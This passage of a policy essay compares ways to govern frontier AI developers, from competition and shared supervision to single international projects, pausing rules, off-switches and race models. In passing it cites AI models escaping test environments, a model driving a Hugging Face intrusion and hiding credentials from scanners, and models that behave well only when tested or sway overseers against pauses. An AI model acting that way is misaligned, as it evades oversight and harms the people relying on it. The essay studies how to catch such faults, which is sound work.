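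The reply is a good one, but it depends in large part on expert evaluators rather than competitors, and evaluators could examine a single developer's models too. Still, competition can do something evaluators cannot, because it gives a customer who hears bad news about one model another to buy.

### Keeping several developers, and stopping them

A market with several developers may not keep them. Buterin dislikes monopoly but doubts that a balance among many powerful AI systems would be stable, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. Ethereum's supporters try to prevent any one program from running more than half of the network. The leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% of the network to below 45%, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce its share. Buterin points out that many markets are natural monopolies. An AI system that could improve itself might pull ahead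 so quickly that nobody could restore the balance.

Forethought is more optimistic. It expects the rising cost of training to reduce the number of developers, though not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, two developers could split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. Governments could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. These measures would also help safety, because competitors could examine the leader's recent models closely.

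Several developers are still harder to stop than one. Buterin says that if he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that let them run only if three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so nobody could keep one company's machines running while shutting down the rest. That would suit an emergency in which the most advanced systems everywhere looked dangerous, but it would be of little use against one developer with one suspicious model, because stopping that developer would mean stopping all the others too.

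## A few developers under common supervision

A common supervisor could stop one developer without stopping all the others, unlike Buterin's chip scheme, if the law let it order a single company to pause a model. People who favour this arrangement think the number of developers matters less than who supervises them. Without a supervisor, a developer that finds a fault in its own model can decide to carry on, whether it is a monopoly or one of many rivals. Forethought's advice is broadly similar. It is unsure whether centralising would be good or bad, so it recommends working towards a good version of either arrangement instead of trying to bring about a single project.

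### Keeping the supervisor out of the business

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an arrangement in which private companies build AGI, people and governments around the world buy shares in them, and the host government sets the rules. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly fits this description. He considers two versions and doesn't favour either. In one, the government might help a single lead company by subsidising it and making it harder for competitors to get chips. In the other, several companies build AGI without such help.

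In both versions the government could ban an unsafe product, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain safety standards. It would also promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom wants that promise to protect investors and give rival countries a stake in the project's success. It might also help catch faults, because officials have less to lose by halting a private company than by halting a state project, where they would have to admit that their own government's work had gone wrong.

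Foreign governments would also have some influence, since they could vote their shares, keep the company out of their markets or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory. Shareholders are a less promising check on safety, because a long halt would cost them money.

Bostrom argues that the number of companies might still matter because if one declines to build a harmful product, a competitor may build it instead. For that reason, anyone who wants the leading developer to have real influence should prefer one company or very few. A supervisor could remove much of this problem by applying the same ban to every company. Bostrom leaves the details of such rules to others.

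### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed some detailed rules on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier. The technology commentator Michael Parekh describes them in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026):

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
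2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models for dangers including loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank examiners do.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. An agency would block models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

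The first rule would cover models that a company never meant to release, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. The second would let someone outside the company act on a bad result. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret.

For the fifth rule, Amodei earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that the second and fifth rules together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run without showing that disaster was imminent. Above the threshold, the company would have to show that its safeguards had kept up. This is similar to MAGIC's stopping rule and has the same difficulty, because the agency would need a way to measure safety that a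 model could not defeat by behaving well in tests.

The fourth rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. A model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successor or interfere with research that might reveal it. A wait gives testers time to find the fault first. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, links the gap to pressure from investors and competition with other companies. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security work.

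The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop rather than slow down, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that runaway improvement might take six generations of models. A 14-day wait per generation would then add 84 days in all, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

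OpenAI's experience also suggests that two weeks is short. Its investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion to the company's models seven or eight weeks after the first warning signs. A 60-day wait would have just covered that period, but it would not have prevented the intrusion, because the rule restricts only the use of a model in AI research and these models were taking a test of hacking skill.

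Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

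Amodei argues that such voluntary steps spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so companies could copy them and still be unsafe. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic speeds up the capabilities race while leading the safety race.

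The other leading companies want limits too, but they disagree about who should enforce them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers would raise only as they prove their safeguards. According to Parekh, they named no enforcer and no role for government.

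### What the American government can do now

Congress has not passed Amodei's law, so American supervision has so far come from the executive branch. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

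The withdrawal showed that the government can stop one company's models within days, without passing a new law or halting the whole industry. It is much weaker evidence that the government can find faults in models. Government access before release may come too late if the company's staff have already been using the model internally for months. Outsiders also have little way to judge how well the testing works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

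President Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no budget and no legal authority. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's technology chief, the government's personnel director, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. The force cannot order a company to do anything, so any compulsion has to come from the agencies its leaders run.

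Ferguson's agency is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The investigation could reveal facts that the companies would rather keep private. But companies could also learn from it that reporting an escape leads to legal trouble, and evaluators that working closely with a developer may make them targets. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem, and American airline staff can now report many of their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. An AI supervisor that depends on companies' reports would probably need a similar rule, with exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing.

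### The industry's own standards body

The three leading companies have been planning their own supervisor. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). In September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

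The model for this body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokerages to belong. An AI body without that legal backing could expel a company that ignored a warning, but the company could carry on training models.

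A body like this could still be useful before Congress acts. Its staff would understand the technology, and it could agree on common tests faster than a legislature. But it needs the other developers to join, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

### Getting a warning to the other developers

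Suppose one company discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide credentials from security scanners, as OpenAI's model did. The other companies need enough detail to reproduce the test, and they have to run it on their own unreleased models. Someone also has to be able to stop a company if its model fails.

When the US Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. Owners may not keep flying those aircraft unless they carry out the required inspections or repairs. AI companies' models differ in design, so an equivalent order would usually have to require a test before it could require a repair. Under Amodei's plan, an agency that received the details of one company's incident could require that test for other companies' models and block any that failed.

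Existing agreements are much weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

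Google and Meta signed a one-page safety accord at the White House that has no penalties or timeline. Microsoft declined to sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call, but an alert under the Paris Call doesn't have to reach Google.

A case from December 2026 shows how companies can cooperate when they want to. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

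The government heard from both companies and coordinated a response. But a week of conflicting public warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

This was a warning about what AI can do, and the weaknesses were in other people's mathematics. A company that reports misalignment is admitting a fault in its own product, so it has more reason to delay. The two companies also withheld their methods, which makes sense when publication would help attackers. But other developers would need the methods behind a misalignment warning to check their own models. A supervisor could pass those methods on in confidence.

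### Antitrust limits

American competition law also limits how far rivals may cooperate without a supervisor. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a test for deception is unlikely to violate it, because each company remains free to build and sell what it likes. An agreement among the three leading companies to hold back new models for 60 days is riskier, because it would limit what customers could buy.

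Arguing that the delay was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, even where the product may be dangerous.

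A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must weigh the benefits of a body's standards work against the harm to competition, and the body can limit any damages it owes by notifying the government in advance. To qualify, it has to be open and balance the interests of those affected, which a group of three companies might fail to do. The law also does not protect the companies that take part.

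Companies would face less antitrust risk under government supervision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court exempted the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise them. If Congress required a waiting period, companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with their competitors. A promise by officials not to sue would protect them less, because customers and state governments can also sue.

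Bostrom's single-company version includes such a promise so that the lead company could buy its competitors. A narrow exemption for safety warnings and coordinated pauses would do less damage to competition, because the rival developers would remain and could still examine one another's models.

### Capture, entrenchment and a single point of failure

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit themselves. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator would end up serving the companies it regulates. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the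 race it wants to slow.

Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean and expert on bank regulation, criticized the banking comparison when speaking to CNBC about Amodei's September proposal for embedded evaluators. CNBC's report appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Hill pointed out that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, force out managers or even close the bank, whereas these evaluators could only investigate and report. She thought they would look like an internal compliance department if a company chose its own evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions.

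The November plan addresses part of this by giving the government power to block a model. It would work best if the agency also chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all the companies, because an evaluator who relies on one company for future work has a reason to go easy on it. Even that might not be enough. Hill notes that bank supervisors have missed major failures and that critics have often accused them of growing too close to the banks.

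Supervision can also protect large companies from new competitors. Hill says that constant oversight is expensive and that big firms can afford it more easily. Webster (2026), in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, similarly asks why the AI companies' plan benefits the frontrunners. Amodei would reply that the rules apply only at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt. The waiting period would also hurt the company with the best model most, because it would gain the most from using that model straight away.

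Losing some competitors may matter less for catching misalignment than how the remaining ones behave. Cotton-Barratt's worry about collusion applies here, because companies that meet regularly under one supervisor could agree not to publicise each other's faults. A duty to disclose serious incidents would make that harder.

A common supervisor may also bring back the single point of failure that supporters of rivalry want to avoid. If all companies have to pass the same official test, they will design their models and safeguards to pass it, and a fault that the test misses could spread across the industry. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a security company that tests unreleased models, told CNBC that a serious risk might appear only under a combination of conditions that no evaluator tries. Political leaders could also press the agency to approve a model to stay ahead of China.

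Amodei's plan includes some protection against this. It would let the government license several testers, who could use different methods. Federal law would set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and companies that followed the rules could still be liable for harm. But a court case usually comes after the harm, and a state would need its own experts and access to a company's unreleased models to notice what the federal agency had missed.

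The law could go further by letting any licensed tester trigger a short halt. Only the agency could lift it, and it would have to publish its reasons. One tester with a good idea could then stop a suspect model even if the agency's own tests had found nothing. This would also cause more false alarms, and companies would press the government to license only testers who rarely raised them.

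## One project with rival teams inside it

A tester who could halt a suspect model would be just as useful if there were only one developer. Several proposals would keep a single developer, so that nobody had to race, and put critics inside it to do the checking that competitors would otherwise do. These critics may depend on the project for pay, promotion and access to the model, while a competitor could criticise it without anyone's permission. The proposals differ in who checks whom, who can stop the work, and how independent the critics would be.

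### An argument from 1946

An early argument for having one organisation both build a dangerous technology and police it concerned nuclear weapons. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) advised the US State Department on how to stop countries from secretly making atomic bombs. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and private groups could carry on safer work, such as medical research. Barnard and colleagues rejected the alternative of a treaty under which each country would run its own nuclear industry and admit inspectors.

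They gave several reasons why inspection alone would fail. Inspectors who never built anything would fall behind the technology, and they could not search for a kind of factory they had never heard of. Good scientists would not want a career auditing other people for bad faith, and one type of plant would need 300 inspectors. An authority that built its own plants could also choose layouts and processes that made missing material easy to notice.

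Much of this carries over to AI. People who train frontier models probably know better where to look for faults than people who only test them, and many skilled researchers would rather build models than audit them. A developer that cared about inspection could also choose a training method that kept a model's reasoning readable, even if another method produced a slightly better model.

However, Barnard and colleagues explained how an authority could catch other people. Any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, so inspectors would only have to find the mine, not prove what its owners meant to do with the ore. An AI authority looking for misalignment would be looking for its own mistakes, and the 1946 plan offers much less guidance on who would notice those. Barnard and colleagues did think it unwise to exclude independent experts from the dangerous work, and they wanted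 the Authority to encourage research in universities and companies. The plan was never tried because, according to Wikipedia's *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*, the Soviet Union vetoed a version of it at the United Nations.

### Several laboratories under one authority

Hausenloy and colleagues allow that MAGIC, the international monopoly that would work in a single secure facility, could instead be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with independent scientific direction. They think varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, but that this arrangement would make security and control harder. They do not develop the idea further.

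If the laboratories were directed independently, one could keep looking for a fault after the others had decided it was not there. But they would need access to one another's models to check them, and MAGIC's security rules, which keep even its own scientists in separate compartments, would make that access harder. MAGIC would also vet research before sharing it with researchers from member countries. Non-compete clauses would bar scientists from similar AI projects after they left. A critic who fell out with one laboratory could at best move to another in the same network, and the authority they had criticised might influence that move.

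Hausenloy and colleagues cite the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, whose plan gives the laboratories more independence. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes a group of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments but not run by them. The laboratories would build safe AI systems to defend people against rogue ones. They would share their progress with each other but keep much of it secret from everyone else. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power.

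Bengio wants to keep out investors and national governments because each would have a conflict of interest. Investors would push for a larger market share. An AI that cannot act by itself is safer, for example, but there are fewer ways to sell it. A government might want to use the technology against other countries or its domestic opponents. Bengio would have democratic governments negotiate the funding together and rule out such aims. A laboratory with several funders could more easily risk annoying one of them, so its critics would have more protection than MAGIC's.

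Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* presents the network as a plan B in case regulation is not enough. The network is meant to avoid a single point of failure, mainly by limiting the damage after a failure. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, the others would have systems at least as capable to resist it with. That is a sensible aim for a plan B, but it does less to help anyone notice the problem before the AI goes rogue.

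The laboratories would have to share their advances to stay evenly matched, but sharing could also spread faults. If they all adopted a training method that taught models to hide deception, the defensive systems might be as untrustworthy as the rogue one. The laboratories would be safer if they shared tests and models freely but kept some of their training methods different. Bengio also leaves open who could order a laboratory to stop. The umbrella organisation would set standards, but it would need the power to enforce them against a laboratory that disagreed.

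### Critics inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse describes in much more detail how a warning would travel through a single American project. Four of the report's seven safety features deal directly with finding faults and acting on them: rules for passing on information, procedures for pausing, an expert board, and separate teams for audit and risk. The other three are an office to track adversaries and plan for crises, research on verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to automate AI research.

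Suppose an engineer suspects that a model in training is trying to manipulate the people overseeing it. The engineer could halt the run by telling one designated person, regardless of either person's rank. Senior staff would take turns in that job and have no contact with the model while on duty, so that it couldn't talk them out of a pause. The engineer's team might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. A credible threat would go to the board within a few more hours, and the board would decide whether to extend the pause.

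Managers may worry that someone with the power to pause work immediately could use it to sabotage the project. Staff could instead request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would review quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks immediate pauses are more cautious, since requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the harm from sabotage.

The same engineer could raise a less urgent worry, such as that a team's tests are too easy, through a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants. A panel of three, ideally from outside the engineer's chain of command, would have to settle the complaint. The engineer could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and could appeal the panel's decision. At agencies where a dissent channel only passes complaints upwards, leaders have little obligation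 to respond.

Fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using such channels. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it is legally untested whether American whistleblower law covers these staff. The law for contractors protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about a model that has not yet done anything. One suggested remedy is to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

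Urgent warnings would go to the President, the board, the auditors and the risk team at the same time. This arrangement is based on CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system might have brought OpenAI's warning signs from May to the leaders who dealt with July's security incident, but only if somebody had recognised the signs as urgent. The project would therefore need a clear list of what to report. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the threshold for reporting well below the one for pausing.

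The separate teams for each line of safety research would meet regularly and could merge if one line looked especially promising. A merger would save effort but also remove the people best placed to notice that the promising idea was wrong.

An audit team would provide more direct criticism, including by showing how the project's alignment methods could fail. Its members could work for a special inspector general, an official outside the project's management who can demand records and question witnesses. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, warned against mixing estimates of a risk with decisions about whether to accept it. It did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate them, because fear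 of China could bias the estimates, and would have them meet every week.

The board's strongest power in the design is to block the project's riskiest steps. Before the project trained a large new model, used it internally or gave it more access, the builders would have to present evidence that this was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, two doubtful members could block any of these steps. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely.

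The board's independence would depend on how its members were appointed. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a nuclear safety board whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three of the five from one party. Qualified candidates could come from evaluators such as METR, since the project may have absorbed most of the companies' staff. After some years of monopoly, however, the only people with recent experience of frontier models might be those who had worked on the project.

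### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a project in which governments check one another. The plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, is based on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join by buying shares. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI.

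If the project hired two developers, they could test each other's models and compete for work, which would preserve some of the benefit of having rivals. The plan does not require this. Outside the project, members could not train models above 10²⁷ floating-point operations without its approval. That limit is a thousand times the one MAGIC suggests, so more outsiders would have experience with large models than under MAGIC.

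MacAskill also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He would accept getting AGI sooner in return for a lead big enough to let the project slow down later. Larger jumps in scale between models would give testers fewer intermediate models in which to notice a fault developing.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a central compromise in which other countries have real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs the project day to day. This makes the plan easier to agree on. But choosing which tests to run and how long to investigate an odd result would probably count as day-to-day decisions.

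Votes would follow ownership, except that companies could own shares but not vote:

- The United States would own 52%.
- The eight other founders would own 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", which obey the training limit and do not attack members, would share 10%.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree, but his draft treaty omits that condition.

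### A vote on a suspect model

Suppose British scientists on the project report that a new model seems to be deceiving its overseers by recognising tests and behaving well only during them. The United States wants to deploy it anyway, and the members vote. Assume that all of them vote and that the United States has 52% of the votes, the share MacAskill intends.

The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. If all eight other founders supported it, the total would be 67%, just enough. If they all opposed it, other countries could still supply the missing votes, since up to 33% of the shares would be outside the founding group.

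The requirement for six founders gives America's allies a reliable veto. Britain could not block deployment alone, but it could with any three other founders, however few shares the four owned, because only five founders would be left in favour. Under the draft treaty, all eight allies together would have 15% of the votes and would need more than 18 additional percentage points from other countries to block deployment. The United States could block it alone under either version.

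The scientists might also want the project to stop training the model. A simple majority would decide that, because a halt to training is not on the list of major decisions. Even if every other voter wanted a halt, they would have only 48% of the vote, so the United States could continue training. It might also keep using the model inside the project, since the draft treaty does not define deployment and members could disagree about whether internal use counts. A model can cause harm without being publicly released, as the one that drove the Hugging Face intrusion did.

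The draft treaty also requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, which could require a halt when there is evidence of deception. But enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision too, so the United States could block enforcement. The members could solve this by agreeing beforehand that such evidence automatically stops training and that resuming requires two-thirds of the votes. The United States would then need its allies' votes to resume training.

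The project also needs a rule for how to count shares that carry no vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project left those shares out of the count, only 77% of the shares would remain. The American 52% would then be 67.5% of the vote, enough for a two-thirds majority without any other country. Calculating majorities from all shares, including those without a vote, would prevent this.

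### Off-switches and divided keys

Besides votes, MacAskill's plan would give leaders of all the founding members access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. He includes the switches mainly in case the United States tried to take sole control after creating AGI, but Britain could also use one to stop a suspect model.

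The plan does not settle whether one founder could force a halt alone. If it could, a country with perhaps 2% of the votes could stop the project, which even 48% of the votes could not otherwise do. MacAskill thinks the United States might well refuse to accept the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if it thought others were breaking the agreement. Britain, for example, could then shrink the project, but training might continue on the other founders' chips. Few governments would destroy expensive equipment over an unconfirmed suspicion. They would be more likely to use a switch they could quickly reverse.

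The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, if that proves technically possible, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. MacAskill mentions Shamir's secret sharing as one method. It hides a key as one point on a mathematical curve and gives each founder a different point. The curve can be chosen so that any six founders' points are enough to reconstruct it and recover the key, while five reveal nothing about the key. Four founders could therefore prevent a model from being unlocked by withholding their points. The method could not stop a model that was already running, because the computers running it would have the unlocked weights.

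Foreign governments would be unusually independent critics because the project would not pay their officials. But as members they would share the profits, which would give them a financial interest in deployment. They might also know little about the model. The plan gives them votes but does not guarantee that their scientists could run their own tests, so they might not learn of faults that would give them reason to vote against deployment.

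### Companies that build on one project's models

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on a single Western project, has suggested a version of the narrow monopoly mentioned in that paper. One project would do all the pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of training) and test for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would adapt and safety-test its models for particular uses.

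Davidson mainly wants to stop the project from becoming too powerful, but the arrangement could also help people trace faults. If only one company's version of a model started hiding its mistakes, the cause would probably be something that company had done. If every version did, the cause would more likely be their shared pre-training, and the companies could press the project to fix it. They would also have a commercial reason to look for such faults, since each would want its version to be more reliable than the others.

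The companies would still depend on the project for their models. A company that publicised a serious fault might fear getting the next model late, so the law would have to guarantee equal access. The companies would also see a model only after the project decided to share it. Davidson would let the project turn its models into AI research agents for its own use, and a fault in those agents could affect the next generation of models before any company could notice it.

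### How the designs compare

| Design | Who checks whom | Who can stop the work | What the critics depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues: MAGIC as a network | Laboratories pursue their own research but have no stated duty to test each other's models | Not settled, though MAGIC would stop building if it could not prove a model safe | MAGIC, for pay, access and permission to share findings |
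| Bengio: non-profit laboratories | Laboratories share results, and an umbrella body sets standards | Not settled | Several governments for most of their money, and perhaps the umbrella body for computing power |
| Hastings-Woodhouse: national project | Auditors and a risk team check the builders, and a board judges the evidence | Technical staff for a short time, then the board; the President can also order a halt | Staff depend on the project; board members would probably depend on the President and Senate for appointment |
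| Forethought: Intelsat for AGI | Governments oversee the companies they hire | A simple majority, so the United States decides; perhaps any founder with an off-switch | Governments are independent, but share the profits and need information from the project |
| Davidson: pre-training project | Companies examine the models they adapt | The project; a company can only refuse to sell its version | Companies depend on the project for new models |

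In most of these designs, the most independent critics have little access to the newest model. The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design comes closest to an exception, because it would have the same access as on-site contractors and its members would not depend on the project's managers for promotion.

### Checks that the project can drop

Forethought's main objection applies to all of these designs to some extent. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that a single project's checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A monopolist that ignores its auditors may lose nothing until a fault causes harm, because it has no competitor that might point out the fault and take its customers.

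Recent dismissals in the United States suggest that even legal protection may not be enough. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, officials much like the auditor Hastings-Woodhouse describes. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies on which Hastings-Woodhouse bases the proposed board.

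A government can also weaken a check without dismissing anyone. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, including whistleblowers, had too few members to decide cases, and thousands of appeals piled up.

One reply is that designers can make a check hard to remove by requiring several independent parties to agree to its removal. Amending MacAskill's treaty would be a major decision, so the American 52% would not be enough. Congress could similarly protect Hastings-Woodhouse's board by law, so that a President would need a new law to abolish it. These rules make open abolition harder, though a government could still ignore them or leave seats empty.

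A rule that stops work by default protects better against neglect. If each new stage needed the board's approval and the board had too few members to vote, the project would have to wait, which would give leaders who wanted to go faster a reason to fill the empty seats. They might choose people who always said yes, so the law would still have to set standards for appointments. Physical controls such as off-switches go further, because the country holding one can use it without a court or a vote.

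Competition does not stop a company from dropping its internal checks either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy that let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single project would not have that excuse, at least if foreign competitors were far behind. This reply is strong for unreleased models, because competitors usually cannot test those today, so the public relies mostly on each company's own checks, which are also a matter of policy.

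The objection is hardest to answer if everyone who could enforce the checks wants to continue. America's allies might vote to deploy a suspect model because they want their share of the profits, and Congress might agree with the President that beating China matters more than a doubtful test result. Requiring more of these parties to agree would not help. If an independent competitor could find the fault, it might still gain by exposing it.

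In the main text of his note, MacAskill tentatively calls a single international project feasible and desirable, but worries that bureaucracy could make it incompetent enough to lose control of its AI. A footnote in Forethought's copy of the note, *An international project to develop AGI*, says he has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, describes the project mainly as a safer alternative to one run by the United States alone, not necessarily as the ideal.

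He gives two reasons for the change. He now puts more weight on the possibility that AI systems improving their own software will cause only a fairly modest acceleration. In that case, a monopoly's power to pause during a sudden leap, one of its main attractions, would be worth less. He also now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If companies have to make their models trustworthy to sell them, there is less to gain from replacing those companies with a monopoly and then trying to rebuild competition inside it.

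## Does competition cut the time spent looking for faults?

MacAskill's second reason for doubt assumes that companies win customers by making their models trustworthy. If they win them by releasing first, competition could cut the time they spend looking for faults, and the case for a monopoly would be stronger. Researchers have modelled this problem since 2013, and some direct evidence has appeared since 2025.

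### Two teams, then five

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

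Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

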